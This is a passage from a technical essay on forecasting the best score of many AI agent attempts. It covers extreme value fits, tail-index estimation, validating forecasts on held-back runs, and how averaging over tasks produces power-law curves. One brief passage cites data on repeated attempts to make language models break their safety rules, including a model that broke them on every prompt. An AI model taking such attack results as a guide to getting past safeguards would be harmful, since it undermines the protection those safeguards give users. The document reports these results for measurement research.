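### Why normal scores seem to have a ceiling

Normally distributed scores have no ceiling, and their tail index is zero, but at any realistic k their maxima look like those of scores with a ceiling.

The cause is that the best of k normally distributed scores approaches the Gumbel limit extremely slowly. Hall proved in 1979, as Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) recount in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, that the largest error from using the Gumbel distribution instead of the exact one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln k, even with the best choice of a_k and b_k. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring k, from 100 attempts to 10,000, and halving it again requires 100 million. According to *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012), exponential scores converge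 very quickly, but for other distributions even a million draws may not be enough.

On a logarithmic axis, the tail of an exponential distribution is a straight line, while that of a normal distribution keeps bending downward. Over a limited range, this bend looks like the approach to a ceiling. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024) reports that Fisher and Tippett noticed this in 1928 and found that a Weibull distribution with a negative index fits normal maxima better than the Gumbel limit does. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), the best index for k normal draws is about −1/(2 ln k), which reaches zero only as k goes to infinity.

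Wadsworth and colleagues give a more exact formula, which puts the index at −0.13 for k = 100 and implies a ceiling 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. For k = 10,000, the index is −0.06 and the ceiling is 7.9 standard deviations above the mean. Because the implied ceiling rises with k, the ceiling at k = 100 is not the limit of an agent's ability.

For forecasting, though, an index of −0.13 is more accurate than the theoretically correct index of zero, even though it implies a ceiling that doesn't exist. In a normal distribution, one attempt in 100 scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 10,000 scores more than 3.72. Extending the tail from the first point to the second with an index of −0.13 gives 3.63, which is 0.09 too low. An index of zero gives 4.05, which is 0.33 too high.

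Someone who is confident that scores are normal needs neither, since they can compute the expected maximum directly. Another option is to subtract the mean from the scores and square the result. In the upper tail, this turns e^(−u²/2) into e^(−y/2), where y = u², so the tail is nearly exponential. Wadsworth and colleagues show that the error then shrinks as 1/(ln k)².

### Are returns logarithmic at best?

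A short argument suggests that the best score from k independent attempts can grow at most logarithmically with k. Under logarithmic growth, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying k by the same factor. Let X be the score of one attempt, let t be a positive number, and let A(t) be the average of e^(tX).

1. The exponential function curves upward, so e raised to t times the expected maximum is no greater than the expected value of e^(tM). This is Jensen's inequality.
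2. M is one of the k scores, so e^(tM) is no greater than the sum of e^(tX) over all k attempts. The average of that sum is k·A(t).
3. Taking logarithms, the expected maximum is at most (ln k + ln A(t))/t.

If A(t) is finite for some t, the best-of-k score can therefore grow no faster than ln k. For normal scores with mean μ, choosing t = √(2 ln k)/σ gives the bound μ + σ√(2 ln k). This familiar formula is an upper limit at every k, which is why it came out too high in the comparison above. The bound doesn't require attempts to be independent, so it also holds when their scores are correlated. It does require every attempt to come from the same distribution, which excludes attempts that build on earlier results.

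Everything depends on A(t) being finite. With a heavy tail it is infinite for every positive t, because e^(tx) grows faster than the chance of a score near x shrinks. The bound then gives no information, and the best score really does grow as k^ξ. The Pareto row in the earlier table is a plain counterexample. (If the variance is finite, a similar argument still limits the gain to σ√k.)

Some distributions fall in between. Suppose improvements multiply, so the logarithm of a program's speed is normal. The speed then has a tail index of zero, but A(t) is infinite, and the best speed grows faster than any power of ln k. If one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of speed, the median best of 1,000 attempts is about 3.2 times as fast as the median best of ten.

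The logarithmic view has some support because no physical quantity is unbounded, and any score with a ceiling has a finite A(t), so the bound must eventually apply. But it can be too loose to matter at any k that anyone will use. Take the agent from earlier whose attempts find, one time in 1,000, an idea worth ten times the usual result. If the usual score is 1, its best-of-k score is 1.09 at ten attempts, 1.86 at 100, 6.69 at 1,000 and almost exactly 10 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase up to 1,000 adds more than the last, even though the ceiling is only 10. On a logarithmic axis this is an S-shaped curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes similar curves for benchmarks that stop at 100 percent, and regards their nearly straight middle section as logarithmic returns. A straight section in measured data may therefore be the middle of such a curve, which will flatten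 at higher k.

The evidence on language models so far leans toward thin tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers from competition mathematics, drew 5,000 continuations of each, and scored them with a grading model. The middle of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail was close to normal. However, these scores are a model's judgments of short texts, and measured speed or accuracy could have a different tail.

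The results from Wang and colleagues' agents are a more direct test. On their 12 tasks, 20 attempts gave between 60 and 94 percent of the gain from about 100 attempts. That share would be 92 percent if scores followed a uniform distribution, 74 percent for a normal one, 62 percent for an exponential one, and only 38 percent for a Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5. All the tasks are well above 38 percent, including those whose scores have no cap.

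This is decent evidence against strongly heavy tails up to about 100 attempts. It is weaker beyond that, because a heavy tail looks thin in a pool that happened to miss the rare high scores. In the same study, when ten-agent teams used a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of about ten teams on the kernel task scored 31.8, far above every other run. This outlier could come from a heavy tail, or from a single method that few teams find and that nobody can improve much further. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts at k = 1,000.

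## Fitting the upper tail from few runs

To forecast the best result of more attempts than the pool contains, an evaluator has to estimate the upper tail of one agent's scores on one task. The usual approach is to fit a curve to only the highest scores, because the best of 10,000 attempts hardly depends on how the mediocre scores are spread.

### The threshold method

Choose a high score u as the threshold, and call the amount by which a run beats it the run's excess. As Engelke and colleagues explain, for most familiar distributions the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the scores below it look like. The chance that an excess is larger than x is

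(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/σ) when ξ is zero. Here ξ is the same tail index as for maxima, and σ is the scale of the tail in score units, not a standard deviation. The forecast takes five steps.

1. Decide how many of the top runs to use, and call this number m. Set u at the next score down. The share of runs above u is then ζ = m/L.
2. Subtract u from each of the m scores.
3. Fit σ and ξ to these excesses.
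4. For the target k, compute the level u + (σ/ξ)[(kζ)^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(kζ) if ξ is zero.
5. To turn this level into a best-of-k score, multiply (kζ)^ξ by Γ(1 − ξ), where Γ is the gamma function. If ξ is zero, add 0.58σ instead.

Step 4 uses the earlier formula for extending a tail, with 1/ζ as the smaller number of attempts. The formula comes from setting the chance that an attempt beats u + x, which is ζ(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), equal to 1/k and solving for x. Step 5 requires ξ < 1 and is accurate once kζ is about ten or more.

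Suppose a pool has 100 runs on a task without a maximum score. The ten best runs scored 61, 63, 64, 66, 68, 70, 73, 76, 81 and 88, and the eleventh scored 60. With m = 10, the threshold is 60, ζ is 0.1, and the average excess is 11. If ξ is zero, the best estimate of σ is the average excess. The level for 1,000 attempts is then 60 + 11 ln 100, or about 111, and the level for 10,000 is about 136.

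Engelke and colleagues describe choosing the threshold as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low threshold includes ordinary runs, which don't follow the tail's shape, while a high one leaves too few runs to fit. The top tenth is a common starting point. The evaluator can repeat the fit with the top 15 and top 20 runs, and should be suspicious if ξ changes a lot. It's best to choose the threshold rule before seeing any forecasts. A pool of 20 runs has no good threshold, because using ten runs puts it near the median.

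### Three ways to estimate the tail index

Maximum likelihood picks the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. It is the usual choice when about 50 or more runs exceed the threshold, and its standard errors are valid when ξ is above −0.5. With few runs, it tends to estimate a ceiling just above the best score. For ξ below −1, the likelihood grows without limit as the ceiling approaches the best score, so software has to find a local peak instead. On the ten example scores, this peak is at ξ = −0.58, which implies a ceiling of 91, only three points above the best run. The evidence for that ceiling is weak, since the likelihood is only 2.2 times as high as with ξ = 0, which implies no ceiling.

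Probability-weighted moments are often steadier in small samples. The method needs two averages: the mean excess A, and the mean B of the smaller excess in every possible pair of runs. In a heavy tail, most excesses are small compared with the mean, so B is small compared with A. The estimates are

ξ = 2 − A/(A − B) and σ = A(1 − ξ).

In the example, A is 11 and B is 5.98, so ξ is −0.19 and σ is 13.1, which implies a ceiling of 129. The method works only if the mean exists, which requires ξ below 1, and the usual standard errors require ξ below 0.5. The estimated ceiling can fall below a score that some run has already reached, so it's worth checking for this.

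Hill's estimator is the average of ln(score/u) over the runs above the threshold u. It applies only to heavy tails and always returns a positive ξ, even if scores have a ceiling. In the example it gives ξ = 0.16, but the result depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluator measured the same runs as gains over a starting program that scores 50, the estimate would rise to 0.67, while the other two methods would give the same ξ. Hill's estimator is useful only when the scale has a natural zero and there is independent reason to expect a heavy tail.

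| Method | ξ | Level at k = 1,000 | Level at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −0.58 | 89 | 91 |
| Probability-weighted moments | −0.19 | 100 | 110 |
| ξ fixed at zero | 0 | 111 | 136 |
| Hill's estimator | 0.16 | 127 | 184 |

All four rows come from the same ten runs. With so few runs, the choice of method matters about as much as the data.

### How far off the tail index can be

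The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m. With 100 runs and ten above the threshold, this is about 0.32 when ξ is near zero. If the true ξ is zero, the estimate could therefore easily be −0.3 or 0.3. The table shows how far above the threshold the forecast would lie in each case.

| Attempts (k) | ξ = −0.3 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7σ | 2.3σ | 3.3σ |
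| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 4.6σ | 9.9σ |
| 10,000 | 2.9σ | 6.9σ | 23σ |

With a threshold of 60 and σ = 11, the forecasts for 10,000 attempts are 92, 136 and 315. These forecasts vary ξ by only about one standard error in each direction. Using a 95 percent interval for ξ would widen their range to between 1.6σ and 115σ above the threshold, or about 78 to 1,325.

The table holds σ fixed, which somewhat exaggerates the problem. When the estimate of ξ is 0.3 too high, the estimate of σ is typically about 30 percent too low, and when the estimate of ξ is too low, the estimate of σ is typically too high. Allowing for this narrows the range at 10,000 attempts from 2.9σ–23σ to roughly 3.8σ–16σ, where σ is the true scale, but this is still too wide for most decisions.

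The standard error falls slowly as runs are added. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 runs above the threshold, or 1,000 in total if the threshold stays at the top tenth. Lowering the threshold to the median of a 100-run pool would put 50 runs above it and give a standard error of 0.14, but the fit would then mostly describe ordinary runs.

### Assuming a normal tail

An evaluator who assumes the shape of the tail doesn't need to estimate ξ. Li and colleagues assume that the top part of the distribution matches a normal curve, while the rest can have any shape. In their experiments, they assume this for the top fifth of scores but fit only the top tenth, to avoid the boundary. Their algorithm has four steps.

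1. Take the top tenth of the scores.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these scores.
3. Work back to the whole normal curve. The top tenth of a normal distribution has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean, and its own standard deviation is 0.411 times the overall one.
4. Forecast the best-of-k score as the curve's mean plus its standard deviation times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

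The ten example scores have a mean of 71 and a standard deviation of 8.16. Dividing 8.16 by 0.411 gives an overall standard deviation of 19.8, and subtracting 1.755 times this from 71 gives a mean of 36.2. The pool's actual mean may be quite different, because the curve only has to match the tail. The forecast is 36.2 + 19.8 × 3.24, or about 100, for 1,000 attempts, and about 113 for 10,000. (The generalized Pareto fit from probability-weighted moments gives 102 and 112 after step 5.)

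Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error. With m now standing for the whole sample, and α for the share of scores in the normal tail, the error is with probability 1 − δ at most a constant times

√(ln k · ln(1/δ)/m) + (1 − α/2)^k.

The left-hand term comes from estimating the curve from a limited sample. The right-hand term covers the chance that all k attempts land below the fitted part of the tail, and it vanishes quickly as k grows. Encouragingly, the bound depends only weakly on k. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 doubles ln k, which raises the left-hand term by only 41 percent. But the proof leaves the constant unspecified, so the bound shows how the error scales but can't give an error bar. The bound also assumes that the tail is exactly normal. An exponential tail fitted to the same ten runs gives a best-of-10,000 score of 142 instead of the normal tail's 113, and the bound does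 not cover this difference.

As evidence for normal tails, Li and colleagues plotted the two sets of 5,000 competition mathematics scores against the values that a normal distribution would give. R², the share of variation that the fit explains, was 0.996 and 0.999 for the top fifth of scores in the two sets, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 when they fitted all the scores. They also checked histograms by eye for nine more partial answers, and the tails looked normal in all nine.

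This supports the assumption for that kind of score, with some reservations. Two sorted lists of numbers nearly always correlate strongly, so an R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds. We can't learn the shape of the tail beyond about one attempt in 5,000 from a sample of 5,000. All 11 sets came from a single small model with a billion parameters, working on problems from one competition.

In the paper's main experiments, Li and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which partial answers should get more attempts. They sampled each candidate 20 to 65 times, so each forecast was based on about two to seven scores in the top tenth. Even with so few scores, choosing by forecast gave a total grade of 91.2 on a total budget of 500 samples per problem, compared with 61.5 when choosing by average score. This shows that the forecasts rank options usefully, but the experiments did not measure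 how close the forecasts came to the best scores that large numbers of attempts would reach.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, in effect assume that ξ is zero. They gave language models many inputs and measured the probability p that the response to each input has a certain property. They wanted to forecast the highest p among tens of thousands of new inputs. Each input therefore corresponds to an attempt, and its score is −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.

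If the best score follows the Gumbel limit, the tail is approximately exponential, so the logarithm of the share of attempts above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as that score increases. The forecast extends that line beyond the observed scores.

1. Sort the L scores and estimate the share of attempts that reach the i-th highest score as i/(L + 1).
2. Fit a line by ordinary least squares that predicts the logarithm of this share from the score, using only the ten highest scores.
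3. Find the score at which the line reaches ln(1/k).

For the ten example scores, the line gives 116 at 1,000 attempts and 143 at 10,000.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 inputs from samples of at most 1,000. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time. This comparison shows the value of concentrating on the tail, but it is not evidence against Li and colleagues' method, which also fits only the tail.

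A forecast with large errors can still be good enough for choosing between two options. Jones and colleagues also used the line to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on generating many inputs with a cheap model or 10 to 100 times fewer with an expensive one. The forecast was right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always picking the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 percent of the time. An evaluator choosing between a cheap agent and an expensive one faces the same kind of decision.

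*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives two conditions for the line to work. First, the logarithm of the share has to stay nearly straight out to one attempt in k, which is not true of normal, lognormal, Pareto or bounded scores. The forecast tends to be too high if the tail is thinner than exponential and too low if it is heavier. Second, the sample has to include the kinds of attempt that will produce the highest scores at the target size.

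Even when both conditions hold, the line is too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that for an exactly exponential tail of scale σ, the forecast exceeds the actual maximum by an average of 0.8σ when k is 10 times the sample size, 1.5σ at 100 times and 2.3σ at 1,000 times. One cause is that the top score in a sample is usually rarer than the assumed 1/(L + 1). Another is that predicting the share from the score, rather than the score from the share, makes the extended line rise too fast.

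An older method they describe removes the bias for exponential tails. The evaluator assigns the i-th highest score the number 1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/L, fits a line that predicts the scores from these numbers, and takes the line's value at 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k as the forecast. In the example, this lowers the forecasts from 116 to 112 and from 143 to 134.

Most of the random error remains. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's cases, a line through the ten highest of 44 scores forecasts the maximum of 891. If the tail is exactly exponential with scale σ, the forecast's root-mean-square error is about 3.2σ, which is larger than the expected gain of about 3.0σ from having 20 times as many attempts. They also prove that any forecast from those ten scores that shifts and stretches with them has an error of at least about 2.3σ. Part of that error comes from luck in the maximum itself, which no method could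 predict.

Fitting the line to more points reduces random error but increases the error caused by any bend in the tail. For one of the scores studied, the average error rose about sixfold when the number of points increased from ten to 500.

On real data, the line's forecasts can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on prompts from real users, with 44 prompts per forecast. For every model, the line was too low at some target sizes. At each model's worst target size, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Bigger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

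### Approaches missing from the pool

Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's attempts hit on an unusual approach that scores far above the rest. The chance that 20 runs contain no such attempt is 0.99^20, or 82 percent. In 1,000 new attempts, at least one will almost certainly find it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula: if a share ε of attempts uses the approach, it is absent from L runs but present among k new ones with probability

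(1 − ε)^L × [1 − (1 − ε)^k].

The forecast is then too low by roughly the gap between the best results of the rare and common approaches. A more flexible curve doesn't help, because the scores in the pool contain no information about the missing approach.

If the approach appears only once in the pool, the forecast can instead be too high. With 100 runs, a 1-in-100 approach has a 37 percent chance of appearing exactly once. If the best of the ten example runs had scored 128 instead of 88, probability-weighted moments would give ξ = 0.34 instead of −0.19, and the forecast level for 10,000 attempts would rise from 110 to 334. That would be far too high if the new approach never scores much above 128. The team's score of 31.8 on Wang and colleagues' kernel task could distort a fit in the same way.

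The evaluator can bound how common a missing approach could be. An approach used by 14 percent of attempts would be absent from 20 runs only 5 percent of the time. With 100 runs, the same is true of an approach used by 3 percent of attempts. A forecast for 10,000 attempts based on 100 runs therefore leaves out possible approaches that turn up anywhere from once in 33 attempts to once in 10,000.

Reading the runs and sorting them by approach gives a little more information. The number of approaches that appear exactly once, divided by the number of runs L, estimates the chance that the next attempt will use an approach not yet in the pool (the Good–Turing estimate). Four such approaches in 100 runs would suggest a chance of about 4 percent. The estimate does not measure how well the new approaches would score, but a high value is a good reason to distrust any fitted tail.

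### What helps, and what it costs

Knowing the maximum possible score is the most effective remedy. If the example task had a maximum score of c = 100, ξ would determine σ, and the estimate of ξ would be the average of ln((c − x)/(c − u)) over the scores x above the threshold. For the ten runs, this average is −0.37, with a standard error of 0.12. The forecast level for 10,000 attempts is then 97, and moving ξ by one standard error in either direction changes it to 93 or 99.

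The drawback is that the ceiling has to be right. If errors in the answer key make 92 the highest achievable score, the forecast will be too high. A ceiling far above the data barely changes the forecast. With a theoretical maximum of 1,000, it would be 134, compared with 136 for an exponential tail without a ceiling.

Evaluators can also pool ξ across tasks. If twelve tasks with ten excesses each share one ξ but have their own σ, all 120 excesses can be used to estimate ξ, and its standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.09. If the true ξ is zero, the forecast at 10,000 attempts then ranges from about 5.1σ to 9.6σ above the threshold. Each task still gets its own forecast, whereas some other methods predict pass@k averaged over many tasks.

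If the tasks differ, a shared ξ is wrong for most of them. Wang and colleagues' kernel curve had almost stopped rising at 100 attempts, while their node-classification curve was still climbing. A single ξ for both would probably make the kernel forecast too high and the node-classification forecast too low. Pooling is safer across similar tasks or several models on the same task.

As a compromise, the evaluator can state beforehand which values of ξ are plausible, in the form of a prior distribution, and combine this with the data. At realistic sample sizes, normal scores look as if ξ were slightly negative, so a reasonable prior might have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the ten excesses gave an estimate of 0.3, the combined estimate would be 0.01, and the forecast for 10,000 attempts would drop from 23σ to about 7.3σ above the threshold. Because the prior supplies 71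 percent of the weight here, the evaluator should report that share and show the forecast under at least one other prior. The prior's mean and standard deviation can also come from estimates on other tasks, which amounts to partial pooling.

With any of these methods, it is better to report a median forecast and a range than an average, because the average over the possible values of ξ is infinite if there is any chance that ξ is 1 or more.

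If large pools exist for other tasks, the errors of past forecasts on those tasks can be used to correct new forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum learned a correction on 33 sets of real user prompts and applied it to seven others. Adding a constant to every forecast reduced the average squared error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0, and rescaling the forecasts as well reduced it by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3. Learning such corrections for research agents would take many runs, since each of the other tasks would need a pool close to the target size.

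None of these remedies reveals an approach that is missing from the sample, though a ceiling limits the resulting error. In a test that Schwarzer and Niekum built so that a rare kind of input was usually absent from the small sample, the learned correction reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six. Retraining the model to have a more regular tail reduced it by a factor of about 60, but that isn't an option for an evaluator who wants to know what an existing agent can do.

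### Checking forecasts on held-back runs

Before trusting a forecast for 10,000 attempts, an evaluator can test the same method at a smaller scale.

1. Draw 20 runs at random from a pool of 100 and hide the other 80.
2. Fit the tail to the 20 runs and forecast the best-of-k score for k = 40 and k = 80.
3. Estimate the true values by averaging over subsets of the 80 hidden runs. Including the 20 fitted runs would make the forecast look better than it is.
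4. Repeat with many random splits and record the errors with their signs.
5. Plot the average error and the typical size of the error against the ratio of k to the number of runs used, here 2 and 4.
6. Do the same for a simple alternative, such as a normal distribution fitted to all 20 runs.

The sign of the forecast errors matters because a wrong tail shape pushes them in one direction. If the scores are normal and the evaluator fits an exponential tail to the top ten of each 20 runs, the forecast is too high on average by about 0.7 standard deviations at k = 40 and about 1.0 at k = 80. Overestimates that grow with k suggest that the tail is thinner than the fit assumes. A single split would not reveal this bias, because the random error of one fit at k = 40 is also about 0.7 standard deviations. Averaging over five separate groups of 20 reduces the random error to about 0.3, which is enough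 to hint at the bias on one task and to show it clearly over several. Repeating the random splits thousands of times adds little, since they reuse the same 100 runs.

Even if the tail is exponential, estimating σ from ten excesses makes the random error grow by about 0.7σ with every tenfold increase in k. Much faster growth suggests that the shape is wrong.

The ratio alone is not enough. Jones and colleagues report their average errors for each combination of sample size and target size, again in powers of ten.

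| Inputs used | Target 10,000 | Target 50,000 | Target 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

With 1,000 inputs, making the target five times larger barely changed the error, while cutting the sample to 100 changed it much more. An evaluator should therefore report the number of runs used along with the ratio. The last column is less reliable because about 100,000 inputs per question allow only one separate test at that size.

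A method that passes the check at a small scale can fail at a larger one, even with the same ratio. Schwarzer and Niekum used samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 inputs to forecast the maximum of ten times as many. For one score, the forecasts were on average 2.5 units too low, 0.4 too high and 3.4 too high, respectively, where a unit is the local slope of the tail. Using 20 runs to forecast the best of 80 tests the tail only as far as results that occur about once in 80 attempts. A ceiling or a new approach that appears once in 2,000 attempts would not change the result of the check, but could still make the forecast for 10,000 badly wrong.

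## Why curves averaged over many tasks look different

Evaluators usually publish one curve for a whole benchmark, which is the average of the curves for its many tasks. This average can have a shape that none of the individual curves has, so a forecast fitted to it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent.

### Three tasks that average to a straight line

Suppose a benchmark has three pass-or-fail tasks, and an agent's chance of success per attempt is 0.1 on task A, 0.01 on task B and 0.001 on task C. The table shows pass@k for each task and its average across the three.

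| Attempts (k) | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a logarithmic axis, each task's curve is a steep S that climbs from 10 to 95 percent as the number of attempts, k, grows about 28-fold. The average climbs more gradually, gaining 32 percentage points between 10 and 100 attempts and 30 between 100 and 1,000, so this part of its curve looks straight. With each tenfold increase in k, the curve for a harder task starts to climb as the curve for an easier one nears 100 percent. After 1,000 attempts, no harder tasks remain, so the average curve flattens.

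Adding a fourth task with a success probability of 0.0001 would extend the nearly straight section to 10,000 attempts, even though the agent would be no better.

The average curve depends on how success rates vary between tasks, not just on their mean. Putting the three tasks' mean of 3.7 percent into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 31 percent at ten attempts and 98 percent at 100, but the true averages are 25 and 58 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that this shortcut always overestimates the average when success probabilities differ.

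### How exponential curves average to a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran language models up to 10,000 times on each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of competition mathematics problems that had at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 percent at 100 attempts to 98.4 percent at 10,000. On programming contests, the much weaker Gemma-2B went from 0.02 percent at one attempt to 7.1 percent at 10,000. The average pass@k, here called c, often followed the formula

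c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants for each model and benchmark. The fit was not universal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's curve on formal mathematical proofs clearly departed from it.

In this formula, −ln c is a power law in k. When c is close to 1, −ln c nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − c, so the failure rate also falls as a power of k. This is puzzling, because the failure rate on a single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

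In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that failures in Brown and colleagues' data fell exponentially on each of 128 mathematics problems, while the average across the problems followed a power law. For Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, they fitted a = 4.11 and b = 0.37. With these values, the formula gives average success rates of 2, 17, 47, 73 and 87 percent for k = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

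Their explanation is that a few very hard tasks dominate the average failure rate at large k. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across tasks. If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero, for positive constants C and b, the average failure rate approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation.

1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p) over p from 0 to 1.
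2. For large k, the agent almost certainly solves any task whose p is much larger than 1/k. Only small p matters, so e^(−kp) can replace (1 − p)^k, and C·p^(b−1) can replace f(p).
3. Substituting z = kp turns the integral into C·k^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z)·z^(b−1) over z from 0 to infinity.
4. That last integral is Γ(b), which does not depend on k.

The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with a success probability below 1/k. Suppose the share of tasks with a success probability below p is √p, so b = 0.5. Then 1 percent of tasks have a success probability below 1 in 10,000, and the average failure rate after 10,000 attempts is 0.9 percent.

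Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law at large k must come from such a distribution. If every task has the same success probability, or if no task is harder than some fixed limit, average failures fall exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a case in between, where very hard tasks exist but are so rare that failures fall faster than any power of k. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data on attempts to make models break their safety rules, Llama 3 8B lacked the hard tasks. It broke its rules on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and the average failure rate of the attacks on it fell faster than a power law.

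A real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so a power law can hold only over a limited range of k. Once the agent has almost certainly solved every task but the hardest, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does after 1,000 attempts in the three-task example.

If some tasks are impossible for the agent, the average levels off below 100 percent. The cause may be the benchmark rather than the agent. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100 percent on Brown and colleagues' grade-school mathematics problems because one answer in the key was wrong. It is hard to tell impossible tasks from very hard ones. The same model failed 87 of 140 programming problems in all 10,000 attempts at each. Singh and Singh calculate that 71.3 percent of the 140 problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts if those 87 are impossible, and 67.8 percent under a standard correction that gives each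 a small chance of success. *UpBench* fits a curve with a ceiling of 57 percent, but the fit has three unknowns and only three data points.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from one family have similar S-curves on a logarithmic axis, with the stronger models' curves further to the left. This would happen if a stronger model multiplied every small success probability by the same factor, because the failure rate depends almost entirely on k·p. An evaluator could then learn the curve's shape from a cheap model and apply it to an expensive one. However, an exact shift would leave b unchanged, and Schaeffer and colleagues' estimates of b for the Pythia family range from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

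### Predicting the average from a few attempts per task

A common forecasting method plots average pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line at small k and extends it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues note that the plotted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and that the errors also differ in size. In their tests, the method often predicted success rates above 100 percent.

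Even without random errors, extrapolating from early points can give wrong predictions. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100 percent at one attempt to 15 percent at ten, and a power law through these two points predicts 0.05 percent at 10,000. The true value is 1.6 percent, about 29 times as high, because nearly all of the remaining failure rate comes from the second term, which shrinks more slowly.

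Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across tasks.

1. Record the number of attempts and successes on each task.
2. Assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
3. Find the α and β that make the recorded counts most probable.
4. Multiply (β + j)/(α + β + j) over all j from 0 to k − 1. The product is the forecast failure rate, and 1 minus the product is the average pass@k.

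With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average success rate is 10 percent for one attempt, 45 percent for ten, 80 percent for 100 and 93 percent for 1,000. Near zero, the beta distribution has the power-law shape with b = α, so the average failure rate here falls as k^(−0.5).

They also give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because another attempt on an easy task adds almost no information about large k. They tested the procedure on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts on each. For k between 10 and 1,000, its forecasts were closer to the true values than forecasts from the straight line or from an earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low at large k.

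Two attempts per task can reveal a lot about how much tasks differ. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted the same kind of distribution to two of five runs by each of 16 models, and predicted the share of programming problems that a model would solve in all five. The average error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 34 for a prediction that assumed all problems were equally hard. The test was made easier by including the two fitted runs in the five. But the share solved in all five runs depends mostly on the easy tasks, while pass@k at large k depends on the hardest.

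The beta distribution can miss very hard tasks completely. On 127 grade-school problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others more than 20 percent of the time. Singh and Singh found that the beta forecast for 1,000 attempts understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. Forecasts for research-agent benchmarks are even more vulnerable to this error because the benchmarks are smaller. Wang and colleagues' study had only 12 tasks, too few to show how common very hard ones are.

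Singh and Singh also give limits that hold for any distribution of difficulty. If a share q of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts each, the expected unsolved share after k attempts, where k is larger than n, lies between q^(k/n) and q. The lower limit applies if all tasks are equally hard, and the upper one if every task is either certain to be solved or impossible. With 20 percent unsolved after 16 attempts, the expected unsolved share is between 4 and 20 percent at 32 attempts and between almost 0 and 20 percent at 1,000, before allowing for sampling error.

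### Graded scores, units and weights

The argument also applies to continuous scores. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a benchmark's average best-of-k score is pass@k averaged over every combination of task and passing threshold. If enough of these combinations have success probabilities near zero, the average gap to a perfect score falls as a power of k. A single graded task can therefore produce a power law, which a single pass-or-fail task cannot. For example, if a task's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(k + 1).

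Evaluators need to put tasks with different units on a common scale before averaging them. They usually subtract a baseline from each score and divide by some unit, such as the gap between a starting program and a reference solution. The choice of baseline only shifts the average curve up or down, but the choice of unit changes its shape, because dividing a task's scores by a smaller number gives that task more weight.

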